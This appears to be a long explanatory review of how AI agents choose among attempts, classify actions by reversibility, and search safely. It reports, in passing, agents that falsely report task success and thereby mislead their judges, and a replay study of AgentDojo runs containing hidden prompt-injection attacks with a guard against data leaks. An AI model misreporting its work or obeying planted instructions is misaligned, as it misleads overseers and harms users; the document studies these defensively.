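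The researchers treated computation as free, so discarding an output was free too. Even so, with a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared. For a weak model, a high enough penalty reduced the best number to zero, meaning the developer should not use the model for the task. At low penalties, some models did best with many more attempts, and the researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference.

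The limit of five attempts comes from mixing easy and hard tasks. For a single task, it is best to keep trying until an answer is accepted if accepted answers are worth having on average, and otherwise to make no attempts. But suppose half the tasks are like the easy one above and half are like the hard one. The software finishes most of the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go mainly to hard tasks, where most accepted answers are wrong. The overall share of accepted answers that are wrong therefore rises from 17% with one attempt to 32% with ten, even though it stays constant for each kind of task.

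With this mixture and no penalty, more attempts always help. The best limit is three attempts with a penalty of 1, one attempt with a penalty of 4, and no attempts with a penalty of 8. Stroebl and colleagues found a similar split in their data, with most exercises either very easy or very hard for a given model.

They also found that sampling more often could not always make up for a weaker model. For several models, regardless of the number of attempts, the answers that passed the tests were less reliable than a single unchecked answer from GPT-4o, a stronger model of the time.

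The same limit appears in mathematics when the verifier checks only the final answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read the solutions behind answers that automatic checks had marked correct. Some of the solutions reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, and drawing more samples did not significantly reduce the problem. A formal proof checker is an exception because it accepts only valid proofs, so a developer can discard any number of failed attempts and trust one that passes.

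### Predicting where more attempts stop helping

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, turns this limit into a formula that developers can use for planning. Let a be the chance that a sample is both right and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. If the software draws N samples and submits one of the accepted ones at random, the chance of submitting a right answer is

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

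The first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted answers that are right, and it does not depend on N. For the hard task above, it is 0.05/0.145, or 34%. The second factor is the chance of getting at least one accepted answer, and it approaches 1 as N grows.

If the software submits the highest-scoring sample instead, the ceiling on accuracy depends on how reliable the highest scores are, which can be better or worse than the average for accepted answers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, choosing by a combined score from many verifiers gave 86–93% right answers, compared with about 81% when language-model judges chose. On a set of difficult science questions, choosing by the combined score gave about 43%, which was worse than asking a single judge once.

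Adding judges may not fix unreliable verification, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. A third of the wrong mathematics answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Replacing one judge's verdict with a majority of nine verdicts raised acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%. Iyengar shows that rechecking lowers the ceiling for a task exactly when it increases acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than acceptance of right ones. On the science questions it did the opposite, and nine verdicts raised the share of right answers by up to 4.8 percentage points.

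A verifier's miss rate also depends on the model it checks. In Iyengar's comparison of 17 models on programming exercises, the tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from one weak model but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stronger models write fewer wrong programs, but those programs are harder to catch. A developer who upgrades the model therefore has to measure the miss rate again instead of assuming it is still 10%.

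Iyengar proposes labeling a small pilot set of tasks by hand, typically with 8 to 64 samples each, and using the formula to decide how to divide the budget between sampling and checking. On new tasks, this came within 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight, while every fixed rule he tested lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case. The formula also shows that sampling can stop once the verifier has accepted an answer, because further samples can't make that answer more reliable. Stopping there saved 5–25% of the budget on programming-contest problems with almost no loss of success.

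A strict verifier needs spare attempts. When a software agent had only one attempt, adding a verifier cut the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct solutions and the agent couldn't replace them. When outputs are easy to discard, a system can keep sampling until the verifier accepts an answer, but this doesn't make the accepted answer more likely to be correct. On the hard task, 66% of accepted answers would still be wrong after thousands of extra draws, while a verifier that passed 1% of wrong answers instead of 10% would reduce that to 16%.

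## Which actions can be undone

When a verifier rejects a program, the software deletes the program and draws another. An agent that has already changed a customer's account must first undo the change, if it can. Actions fall into three kinds:

- After a reversible action, the agent can restore the earlier state exactly.
- A compensable action leaves some difference behind, but a known further step makes it good at a limited price. A booking that the customer can cancel for a fee is compensable.
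- An irreversible action, such as disclosing a secret, has no acceptable remedy.

Research on automated planning uses a simpler definition, which Kang, Cho and colleagues explain in *POLAR* (2026). An action is reversible if some sequence of further actions leads back to the starting state. This works well for a puzzle, where the state includes everything that matters, but an agent's records usually leave out what other people have learned or done since it acted.

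Waghmare and Sufi therefore set three conditions for exact restoration:

1. The system has a full record of the earlier state, from a version history or a copy saved before the action.
2. The agent already has permission to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A log of the agent's changes may meet the first condition and neither of the others.

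The definition must also specify which part of the world has to return to its earlier state. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in only one direction. Restoring a deleted file doesn't return the minute spent restoring it, but most people would still call the deletion reversible.

### Four examples

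| Action | Earlier state on record? | Agent can write it back? | Free of outsiders? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a private file that has a saved copy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reversible |
| Publishing a post, then deleting it | Yes | Yes | No | Irreversible |
| Refunding $989.70 to the wrong card | Yes | No | No | Compensable at best |
| Editing a database entry that a colleague has since used | Yes, if the agent saved the old value | Usually | No, if the colleague counts | Depends on the colleague's work |

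Deleting the file is reversible only while all three conditions hold. The agent can't undo the deletion alone if an administrator has to restore the copy, and nobody can undo it if no copy was kept. The post fails the third condition as soon as someone outside the company reads it.

The shop can make up for a mistaken refund only if it can count on the customer to accept a new charge. If the agent instead charges a customer by accident, the mistake is easier to fix, because the shop can return the money itself and lose only the processing fee.

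In the database case, an edit can stop being reversible once someone uses the new value. Suppose the agent changes a price from $40 to $30 by mistake, and a colleague then calculates a discount from the $30. Restoring the $40 corrects the price but leaves the discount wrong. Restoring the whole database removes both errors, but it also deletes everything else people have entered since.

### Sorting 536 tools into five classes

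In November 2026 Waghmare and Sufi published a system that sorts agents' actions into five classes. They applied it to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act | 333 |
| R1, restorable | The agent restores the exact earlier state | Act, then tell the user | 31 |
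| R2, compensable | A known further step at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or use an agreed budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | No remedy exists | Never act without explicit permission | 115 |

R3 also covers any change to passwords, access rights or the availability of a service, even if the agent could undo it. Under the suggested policy, an agent could use about two-thirds of the tools without asking first.

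The class can depend on how the agent uses a tool. For example, a file-editing tool has no effect when it only previews an edit. The system assigns a lower class only when a request matches a narrow, listed form, and it treats any tool it doesn't recognize as irreversible. This caution is reasonable because harmless-looking requests can have effects. A database command that begins with SELECT normally just reads data, but it can call a function that changes the data.

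The protocol already lets a tool's makers attach hints about whether the tool only reads, can destroy data or reaches outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi used these hints to assign 481 tools to their classes, and 118 (24.5%) ended up in a different class from the one in their registry. None of the hints covers compensation, so all 13 compensable tools in the comparison were among the 118. With the hints alone, 20 tools that need approval under the registry would have run without it, and 41 that don't need approval would have required it.

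The registry's labels are drafts prepared with AI assistance. In a review of 150 labels, the reviewer rated 148 tools and agreed with the registry's class for 75 (50.7%). The reviewer chose a higher class, meaning the action was harder to undo, for 67 and a lower class for six.

Most of the disagreement was in the middle classes. The reviewer agreed with 58 of the 68 labels at the two ends of the scale, but with only 17 of the 80 labels in between. Of the 31 tools that the registry called restorable, the reviewer accepted one. The sample included every restorable and compensable tool, although these make up less than a tenth of the registry, so weighting each class by its share of the registry raises the overall agreement to about 74%.

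Neither percentage measures accuracy. Sufi, who wrote the study with Waghmare, was the only reviewer, and approved 139 of the 148 ratings in batches after an AI system proposed them. At least one proposal was wrong: the AI labeled a browser search tool as having no effect, even though the tool has an option that writes the results to a file. A planned comparison between three people did not take place.

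Some of the disagreements came from unclear definitions. When an agent edits a shared document, the software may notify other people. The registry's labels are based only on whether the agent can undo the edit, but a reviewer who counts the notification as a disclosure could call the same edit irreversible. Until the definitions are clarified, a developer can't rely on a "restorable" label without checking which effects it covers.

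### Replaying recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi next counted how often different approval rules would have stopped an agent in 2,158 recorded runs. About half came from τ²-Bench, and the rest from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads. Of the runs, 1,209 were harmless and 949 contained a planted attack. The agent was always Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

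Their guard uses the five classes and also watches for leaks. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every request that could carry data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. The table compares it with two simpler rules:

| Rule | Attack actions stopped (of 29) | Approval requests in harmless runs | Successful harmless runs with no request (of 770) |
|---|---|---|---|
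| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 | 312 |
| Ask before any change | 18 | 1,895 | 118 |
| Use the guard | 29 | 1,904 | 119 |
| Use the guard and save copies of private files | 29 | 1,903 | 120 |

The guard stopped 11 more attack actions than the rule of asking before any change, but it also made nine more requests in the harmless runs. Its advantage came entirely from treating web retrieval as a possible leak.

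Sorting actions by reversibility did not reduce the number of interruptions. The guard would have interrupted about 85% of the harmless runs that had originally succeeded. Saving copies made 15 file changes restorable, but 14 of those changes were in attack runs, so saving copies removed only one request from the harmless runs.

The researchers counted requests in old recordings without rerunning the agents, so the study can't show what would have happened after a refusal. They also left out 18 of the 47 successful attacks because they could not identify the action responsible.

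Blocking every action that lacks a good undo has drawbacks. Kang and colleagues built a gate that scored each change from 0 to 1 and refused anything below 0.8. An action that can be undone exactly scores up to 1, one that can only be compensated for loses points according to the effects that remain, and an irreversible one scores 0. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so editing a file and then emailing it to a customer scores 0.

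In tests of six models on three kinds of customer-service work, average task scores rose with the gate in only eight of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, four models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points. On retail tasks, one of the stronger models fell from 0.38 to 0.17. One possible reason is that many useful retail actions, such as issuing a correct refund, are hard to undo. Task scores don't directly measure prevented harm, so the gate may have stopped some damage that these figures don't reflect.

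### When an undo command fails

Waghmare and Sufi also carried out actions and tried to reverse them. In one set of tests, an agent edited a text file, and sometimes a second writer edited it afterward. The researchers then compared three ways of removing the agent's edit.

Restoring a saved copy of the whole file fully undid the agent's edit when nobody else had changed the file. When a second writer had changed a different paragraph, restoring the copy erased that writer's work in all four versions of the test. A more cautious method restored the copy only if the file had not changed since the agent's edit, and otherwise left the file for a person to resolve. A third method compared the original, the agent's version and the latest version, then removed only the agent's edit. This preserved the second writer's paragraph, but when both had edited the same line, this method also left the file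 unchanged.

They found similar problems with Git, the system most programmers use to record versions of their code. Git has a standard command for undoing the latest commit, or recorded set of changes. The command worked for an ordinary commit. When the agent's commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the command restored the files but not Git's record of the unfinished merge. When a colleague had since added another commit, the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. They prevented this with a check that the agent's commit was still the latest, which stopped the undo if it wasn't.

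The clearest example came from SQLite, a small database program. The agent created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and the researchers undid the agent's action by deleting the table. This returned the database exactly to its original state, but it also deleted the colleague's row. A test that only compared the database before the agent's action and after the undo would have passed.

SQLite's rollback command could not reverse a changed value either, because the tool had made the change permanent before it returned its result. The researchers could restore the old value if they had saved it beforehand. They did this with a command that changed the entry only if it still held the agent's value, so it did not overwrite a colleague's later correction.

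Whether closing a browser tab can be undone depends on the browser and on what the tab contains. In the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not Safari, reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor, which allows formatting such as bold, was lost in all three. A classifier that is given only the name of the action can't distinguish these cases.

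The tests were small and used invented files on local machines. The researchers chose cases likely to reveal problems, so the results don't show how often undo commands fail in practice. They also made the later changes one at a time, so the tests didn't cover further failures that could occur when two people write at once. The results do show that a usable undo command needs to check for later work before it runs. Rollback systems for agents try to build in such protections.

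### How often agents take irreversible actions

Irreversible actions appear to be a small share of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents in late 2025 and early 2026. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

Anthropic's Claude model labeled the calls, and privacy rules prevented staff from reading the underlying data. Claude had each call and its context but could not follow the agent through a whole session or always distinguish real actions from simulated ones. Anthropic could not tell, for example, whether the financial trades that agents ordered went through.

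Anthropic's 0.8% is much lower than the 21.5% of tools that Waghmare and Sufi labeled irreversible. Their registry lists each tool once, however rarely agents use it, while Anthropic counted calls. Nearly half of those calls were for software engineering, where an agent may edit files hundreds of times in one job. The two studies also judged irreversibility differently.

The share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be far higher than 0.8%. Suppose one coding agent makes 992 reversible edits, while eight customer-service agents each make one call, which emails a customer. Only 0.8% of the calls are then irreversible, but eight of the nine tasks include one. If irreversible calls were instead spread at random, a task with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. The real share depends on how these calls are distributed across tasks, which can't be determined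 from Anthropic's sample.

The share of risk from irreversible calls depends on how often each kind of call goes wrong and how much harm results. If every call is equally likely to be a mistake, and a mistake costs $10 when the action is reversible and $5,000 when it isn't, the 0.8% of calls that are irreversible account for about 80% of the expected loss. A developer who reviews only those calls could address most of the risk without interrupting the other 99.2%. This requires accurate labels, because mislabeling even a few irreversible calls would leave much of the risk unreviewed.

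### The value of waiting

The economic argument for caution comes from decisions about land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area. Development is permanent, while preserving the area for now leaves both choices open. If the planner will learn more before deciding again, waiting is worth more than a simple comparison of expected benefits suggests. Claude Henry described the same "irreversibility effect" that year.

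The same reasoning applies to an agent's decision. Suppose an action has a 0.9 probability of being right, and it gains 10 points if it is right and loses 80 if it is wrong. Checking first would lose 2 points but show whether the action is right.

| Choice | Result if right (90%) | Result if wrong (10%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once, with no way to undo an error | +10 | −80 | +1 |
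| Check first, and act only if right | +8 | −2 | +7 |
| Act at once, and undo an error for 5 | +10 | −5 | +8.5 |

Acting at once is better than doing nothing, since +1 is more than zero, but checking first is better still. In Fisher (1997), *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, the value of waiting is the expected result of choosing after learning the answer, minus the best expected result of choosing now:

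E[max(act, hold back)] − max(E[act], E[hold back]).

Here E means the average over possible outcomes. An agent that knew the answer would gain 10 nine times out of ten and otherwise hold back, for an average of 9. Acting now gives an average of 1, so knowing the answer adds 8. Getting the answer subtracts only 2, so it is worth getting.

The 8 is also 0.1 × 80, the expected loss from errors. The two are equal because, as Graham-Tomasi (1985) shows in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, the extra benefit needed to justify committing early is the expected loss in the cases the decision-maker would reverse if they could.

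If undoing an error costs 5, the expected loss from acting without checking falls from 8 to 0.5, which is less than the cost of the check. With these numbers, acting without checking is better whenever undoing an error costs less than 20.

This comparison assumes that somebody notices every error in time. If nobody notices an error in time, the loss is 80, even though the action could have been undone. People must therefore catch more than 80% of errors in time for acting at once to be better than checking first. Monitoring is still needed when an action is easy to undo, but it can take place after the action.

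A check that never blocks a correct action beats acting at once with no undo if it catches more than a quarter of errors. Fisher stresses that postponing has value only because the decision-maker learns something. If a person clicks "approve" without reading the request, the pause wastes time and the expected loss stays at 8. The argument compares only average results, so it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

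Waiting can itself do permanent harm. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of climate policy. Postponing action avoids spending that nobody can recover, but warming continues in the meantime. An agent that waits for approval while a server is failing faces the same kind of choice, and the developer has to count the damage from waiting as a drawback of requiring approval.

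The value of waiting may also matter less than getting the basic estimates right. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which the value of waiting justified preserving more forest but affected the decision much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. Similarly, if the loss in the agent example were 8 instead of 80, the most a check could save would fall from 8 to 0.8, and checking would no longer be worthwhile.

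### Measuring lost options

In these examples, somebody has listed the possible outcomes in advance. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it for good results, have looked for a way to penalize lost options without such a list. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed one at DeepMind. Their penalty compares the current state x with a baseline state b, which stands for how things would otherwise have been:

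penalty = average over all states s of max(R(b, s) − R(x, s), 0).

In the simplest version, R(x, s) is 1 if the agent can get from x to s, and 0 if it can't. The penalty is then the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach.

Suppose a room holds three vases, each either intact or broken, which makes eight possible states, all reachable from the start. Breaking one vase makes four states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking all three leaves only one reachable, for a penalty of 0.875. An older measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline. It gave the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so an agent that had broken one vase had no reason to spare the others.

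The agent's total reward is its reward for the task minus the weighted penalty, where the weight sets how much side effects matter. Unlike a flat ban on irreversible actions, this lets the agent break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette is large. It still discourages the agent from breaking a vase to save a few steps.

The choice of baseline affects how the agent treats other people. In a simulated sushi restaurant, an agent whose baseline was the starting state took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because eating is irreversible. Restoring a whole file similarly erased the second writer's work, because both methods treat every change since the start as something to prevent or undo.

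Another problem appears if the baseline is instead what would have happened had the agent never acted. In one test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back to break, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step. They also simulated what would follow, so that the penalty included delayed effects such as a vase falling off the belt later.

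The experiments used gridworlds, which are tiny simulated environments made of squares. Computing the measure exactly requires calculating how reachable every state is from every other, which quickly becomes impractical. A room with 30 vases, each either intact or broken, has about a billion states. Doing nothing is also a poor baseline for some tasks. An agent driving a car on a winding road would crash at almost any moment if it did nothing. The crash would spill the passenger's coffee anyway, so the agent would receive no penalty for spilling it.

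## Letting an agent try several times and keep one attempt

An agent can avoid having to undo an action by first trying it in a disposable copy of its environment. Such copies allow best-of-n selection to extend from text to actions. The agent attempts a task several times, a judge compares the results, and the system keeps one. But if the shop ran its returns agent ten times on the live payment system, it could send ten refunds of $989.70, and picking the best attempt afterwards would not reverse the other nine.

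Best-of-n therefore has three requirements when outputs are actions:

1. Every attempt starts from the same state. If one attempt has already edited the file, the next is no longer a try at the same task.
2. No attempt affects another attempt, or anything outside the system, before the judge has chosen.
3. The judge can tell from the record of an attempt whether it succeeded.

For much office work, virtual machines meet the first two requirements. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software. A developer can save, copy or delete it along with its files and running programs. If the developer keeps one machine and deletes the rest, the commit point moves to when the developer chooses which one to keep.

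Running many copies at once takes a lot of memory. *BUNSHINRL* (Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each copy needs 4 GB, so 256 simultaneous attempts need a terabyte. Copying only the files would take fewer resources, but it would miss whatever the open programs hold in memory. The paper's system briefly freezes a running workspace, rebuilds its programs in a second one, and lets the two share memory until one of them changes it. This cut peak memory use by up to 43%.

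### Where to make the choice

A system can select at different points in a task:

- **Whole attempts.** The agent runs the task to the end several times, and the judge picks one finished run.
- **Single steps.** The agent proposes several next actions, the judge picks one, and only that action runs.
- **Predicted consequences.** Before choosing a step, the system works out what each proposed action would lead to. A model can predict the result, or the system can run the action in a copy and look.

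A judge that compares whole attempts can see what happened in each one, but by then the agent has already acted in the attempts that get rejected. If the judge instead chooses among proposed actions at each step, the rejected ones are never carried out, so discarding them is about as easy as discarding text. However, the judge then has to assess each action before its effects are visible.

Suppose 95% of the steps an agent proposes are acceptable, one bad step ruins the task, and the judge makes no mistakes. A 50-step attempt succeeds with probability 0.95^50, or 7.7%, so getting one success takes about 13 attempts, or 650 steps, on average. If the judge can check each step before it takes effect, the agent retries only the bad ones and needs to propose an average of 50/0.95, or about 53, steps.

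| Steps in the task | Attempts that succeed | Average attempts for one success | Total steps, choosing whole attempts | Total draws, choosing each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 1.7 | 17 | 11 |
| 50 | 7.7% | 13 | 650 | 53 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 169 | 16,900 | 105 |

Doubling the task from 50 steps to 100 doubles the number of draws needed when selecting each step separately, but multiplies the work by 26 when selecting among whole attempts.

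Step selection loses some of this advantage when the judge makes mistakes, because it relies on the judge 50 times in a row. If the judge accepts every good step and 10% of bad ones, the finished task is free of bad steps 77% of the time. If it accepts half the bad steps, this falls to 27%. That is worse than using a judge that sees only finished attempts and accepts 10% of the failed ones, where about 45% of accepted attempts would be successes. So step selection is worthwhile only if the judge can recognize most bad steps before the agent takes them.

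*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves a related result for cases in which no single step is fatal. In its model, each of m steps earns a score between 0 and 1, and the score of the whole block is the average. To raise this average by ε above its usual level μ, selection among whole blocks needs a number of samples that grows like e^(mε²), up to a constant in the exponent. If each step scores either 0 or 1, selection at each step needs only about

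log(1 − μ − ε) / log(1 − μ)

draws per step, however long the block is.

Suppose half of all steps score 1, the rest score 0, and the developer wants an average of 0.7. The formula gives 1.7, so two draws per step are enough. If the developer instead draws whole blocks of 100 steps, the chance that a block reaches 0.7 is below 1 in 2,900, according to the bound used in the proof. For blocks of 200 steps, it is below 1 in 8 million. Long blocks are hard to improve because good and bad steps average out, so nearly every block scores close to 0.5. The paper acknowledges that real model outputs don't consist of independent steps whose scores average, and that scoring every step can be too expensive when the reward model is large.

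### Ten runs of a desktop task

*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of choosing among an agent's complete attempts at a computer task. The researchers ran their method, "behavior best-of-N", which they later renamed Behavior Judge, on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday work on a Linux desktop. For each attempt, a model compares the screenshots before and after every action and writes down what changed. A second model reads these accounts side by side and picks one attempt.

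A single GPT-5 run succeeded 62.6% of the time, and choosing among ten runs raised this to 69.9%. Choosing among five runs each from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave 72.6%, about level with the 72.36% reported for people. A run cost $0.72 on average, so keeping one GPT-5 run of ten meant discarding $6.48 of runs per task. Since the gain was 7.3 percentage points, each additional task completed required about $89 of discarded runs, before paying for the judge. This may be good value for a task that would otherwise take someone a morning, but it is far more than the few cents that best-of-n costs for a paragraph.

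The choice mattered in the 159 tasks where the ten runs included both successes and failures. According to the benchmark's automatic checks, the judge picked a successful run in 78.4% of these. When people reviewed the apparent errors, the figure rose to 92.8%, because the checks recognized only one way of doing each task. Most of the remaining errors began with a wrong account of what had happened. In one, the model overlooked a minus sign and reported that the agent had set a photo's vibrancy to 17 instead of −17.

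How the judge chose among runs also mattered. With ten runs from the weaker GPT-5 Mini, comparing them side by side gave 60.2%. Scoring each run separately and keeping the one with the highest score gave 50.4%, barely above the 49.8% average for a single run.

Using a wider mix of models raised the share of tasks that at least one run solved, but the judge didn't always pick a successful run. With two runs each from GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, at least one run succeeded on 79.1% of tasks, and the run the judge picked succeeded on 71.6%. With one run from each of four models, at least one succeeded on 80.5%, but the judge's pick succeeded on only 68.4%.

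Other judges do worse, as the earlier results on imperfect verifiers suggest. In *SkillTV-Bench* (2026), which used 14 tasks, letting GPT-5.2 choose among ten attempts gave slightly worse results than taking a single attempt. *OSReward* (2026) found that judges for computer-use agents erred mainly by accepting unfinished tasks, because the judges relied more on the agent's written history than on the screen. An agent that wrongly reports success can therefore mislead its judge.

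Training a model specifically to judge attempts helps. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), a small model trained on examples of agents' mistakes chose among finished attempts at command-line tasks, and the attempts it chose succeeded 90.2% of the time. When the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same attempts, its choices succeeded 84.3% of the time.

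### Checking steps in a coding task

Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, compared selection among whole attempts and single steps on the same 500 programming problems. Their own method uses a small trained model to score each action that the coding agent proposes. If the score is high, the action runs. If it is low, the agent proposes alternatives, and the small model predicts what each would do to the code and picks one. These are the results with MiniMax-M2.7 as the agent:

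| Method | Problems solved | Cost (one run = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Best of three runs, judged by the agent's own model | 75.9% | 3.50 |
| Best of three proposals at every step, judged by the agent's own model | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| Best of three proposals at every step, judged by a small untrained model | 76.4% | 2.26 |
| Alternatives at 3.4% of steps, judged by a small trained model | 77.2% | 1.09 |
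| Best of three runs, with a perfect judge | 82.2% | 3.00 |

Selective checking had the best result of any real judge and cost 9% more than a single run, not counting the computing for the small model. The differences are modest given that results varied by roughly a percentage point between repeats. With a second coding agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, selective checking and choosing among three whole runs both scored 74.3%, but choosing among whole runs cost nearly four times as much.

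These gains are far smaller than those in the 95% example, partly because the agent was already reliable. If one bad step ruined a run, a 75.5% success rate over about 46 steps would mean that 99.4% of steps were acceptable. With a perfect judge, the agent would then need only 1.3 runs per success, so selecting individual steps could save little. In practice, a coding agent can also notice a bad edit and fix it, so many bad steps don't ruin the run.

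The attempts weren't independent either. If each run had its own 75.5% chance of success on every problem, a judge that always picked a successful run when there was one would reach 98.5% with three runs. In the actual runs, such a judge reached only 82.2%, because the agent failed some problems every time. More attempts help only with mistakes that vary from run to run.

### Searching a website by going back

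Restarting after each failure wastes the good steps at the beginning of a run. Tree search avoids this by returning to an earlier point and trying a different branch. Koh, McAleer and colleagues introduced it for agents on realistic websites in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024). Their agent proposes up to five actions from a page, and the software carries them out on a simulated site. A model scores the resulting pages, and the search continues from the most promising one. To go back, the software resets the whole site and replays the actions that led to the earlier page.

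On 200 tasks, the agent succeeded 24.5% of the time without search. Choosing among whole attempts raised the success rate to about 30%, where it leveled off after seven attempts. Tree search reached 37.0% but used much more computing. A smaller tree search, which used about as much computing as five whole attempts, reached 32.0%. If every page had been scored perfectly, the larger search would have reached 43.5%.

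*Agent Alpha* (Tang, Chen and Lan, 2026) applies tree search to desktop tasks and presents it as an improvement on behavior best-of-N. The system keeps a promising beginning and tries different continuations from it. Its judge compares alternative actions together, using the result of each. The system succeeded on about 77% of OSWorld tasks, well above the rate for methods that choose among whole runs with comparable computing.

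Both systems need an environment they can return to an earlier state. On a real shopping site, going back doesn't cancel an order the agent placed while exploring a branch. Koh and colleagues therefore say that a deployed system should keep destructive actions out of the search. They also argue that this is easier with tree search than with whole attempts, which the agent has to finish before the judge sees them. But a ban on placing orders would prevent the agent from completing tasks that require one.

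### Committing during a search

In *WEBOPERATOR*, Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025) let the agent take such actions but change how the search treats them. They call an action destructive if it changes anything lasting, such as data on the website's server or cookies in the browser. This is broader than "irreversible", since adding an item to a basket could count even though the agent can remove it again.

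WebOperator handles these actions in four steps:

1. **Check before running.** Simple rules flag clicks on buttons and presses of the Enter key, which often submit forms. They exempt buttons with labels such as "back", "search" or "refresh", and treat links and scrolling as safe.
2. **Defer.** The search tries safe actions first. It keeps at most one flagged action waiting, the one with the highest score, because running it would make the others irrelevant.
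3. **Check after running.** The software looks at the requests that the browser sent. A GET request normally just fetches data, while a POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE request usually changes something on the server.
4. **Discard the tree.** If the action did change something, the software marks every earlier page as invalid. The current page becomes the starting point of a new search.

The last step discards the tree of earlier exploration so that the agent doesn't act on an outdated picture of the site. It doesn't undo anything the agent has done. Suppose the agent has explored six pages of a shop and then submits an order. The saved pages may show a full basket and an item in stock, but the basket is now empty and the item may be gone. Going back to one of those pages and replaying its steps could fail, or could order the item again.

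Only about 37% of the actions flagged in advance turned out to be destructive, but the false alarms do little harm because the search postpones flagged actions instead of refusing them. Misses are more serious. If a link deletes a record, the first check lets it through and the second detects the deletion only after it has happened. Treating GET requests as harmless also misses any private data an agent leaks in a web address.

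WebOperator completed 54.6% of the 812 tasks in WebArena, a set of simulated websites, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. About 40% of the successful runs went back at least once. To see which parts of the system mattered, Dihan and colleagues added them one at a time on a subset of 155 tasks:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Several proposals per step, no going back | 54.8% |
| With basic tree search | 51.6% |
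| With handling of destructive actions and faster ways to go back | 51.6% |
| With rules for which action to try next, including deferral | 58.7% |
| With a trial replay in a separate browser tab before going back | 60.0% |

Basic tree search made the agent slightly worse, though by only five tasks. Detecting destructive actions and discarding the tree did not raise the overall success rate until the system also used this information to decide what to try next. The test measured completed tasks, not damage, so it can't show how many unwanted orders or deletions the precautions prevented.

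### Trying each action in a cloned machine

If a system can't undo its actions in the real environment, it can try to predict where each action would lead, using what researchers call a world model. For a computer-use agent, the world model might describe the screen that would appear after clicking a button. A wrong prediction can mislead the judge, so a poor result might come from either the world model or the judge.

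*Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu et al., 2026) separated the two by replacing predictions with real outcomes. At each step of a desktop task, the agent proposed three actions. The software saved the state of the virtual machine, carried out one action, took screenshots and restored the saved state before trying the next. The judge then chose among the three after seeing their actual results. Fewer than 1% of the trial results differed from what later happened, mostly because of details such as advertisements on a web page.

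They ran this on 360 OSWorld tasks with and without a tutorial, a set of written instructions for the task at hand. People had checked 110 of the tutorials by following them, and an AI model with web search had written the other 250. The table gives success rates for Qwen3-VL-32B, a mid-sized open model that served as both agent and judge, with up to 50 steps per task:

| What the judge saw for each proposal | Without tutorial | With tutorial |
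|---|---|---|
| The proposed action only | 47.4% | 57.4% |
| A written prediction, one step ahead | 48.2% | 54.0% |
| A written prediction, two steps ahead | 49.4% | 51.5% |
| Real screenshots, one step ahead | 46.8% | 57.5% |
| Real screenshots, two steps ahead | 50.6% | 57.7% |
| Real screenshots, three steps ahead | Not tested | 58.0% |

With a tutorial, seeing the true future raised success by at most 0.6 percentage points, well within the variation between repeats. Without one, looking two steps ahead raised success from 47.4% to 50.6%. The tutorial raised success by ten points. It probably gave the judge much of the information that the trial runs would have revealed, such as which menu leads to the right setting.

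The main weakness was the judge, and better predictions would not have fixed its two most common errors. An AI model sorted 2,116 failed runs by cause, and the most common was misjudging whether the task was finished. The judge would choose the action that ended the task while work remained, even when given accurate screenshots. The next most common was failing to recognize progress, so that the judge kept choosing the same unsuccessful action.

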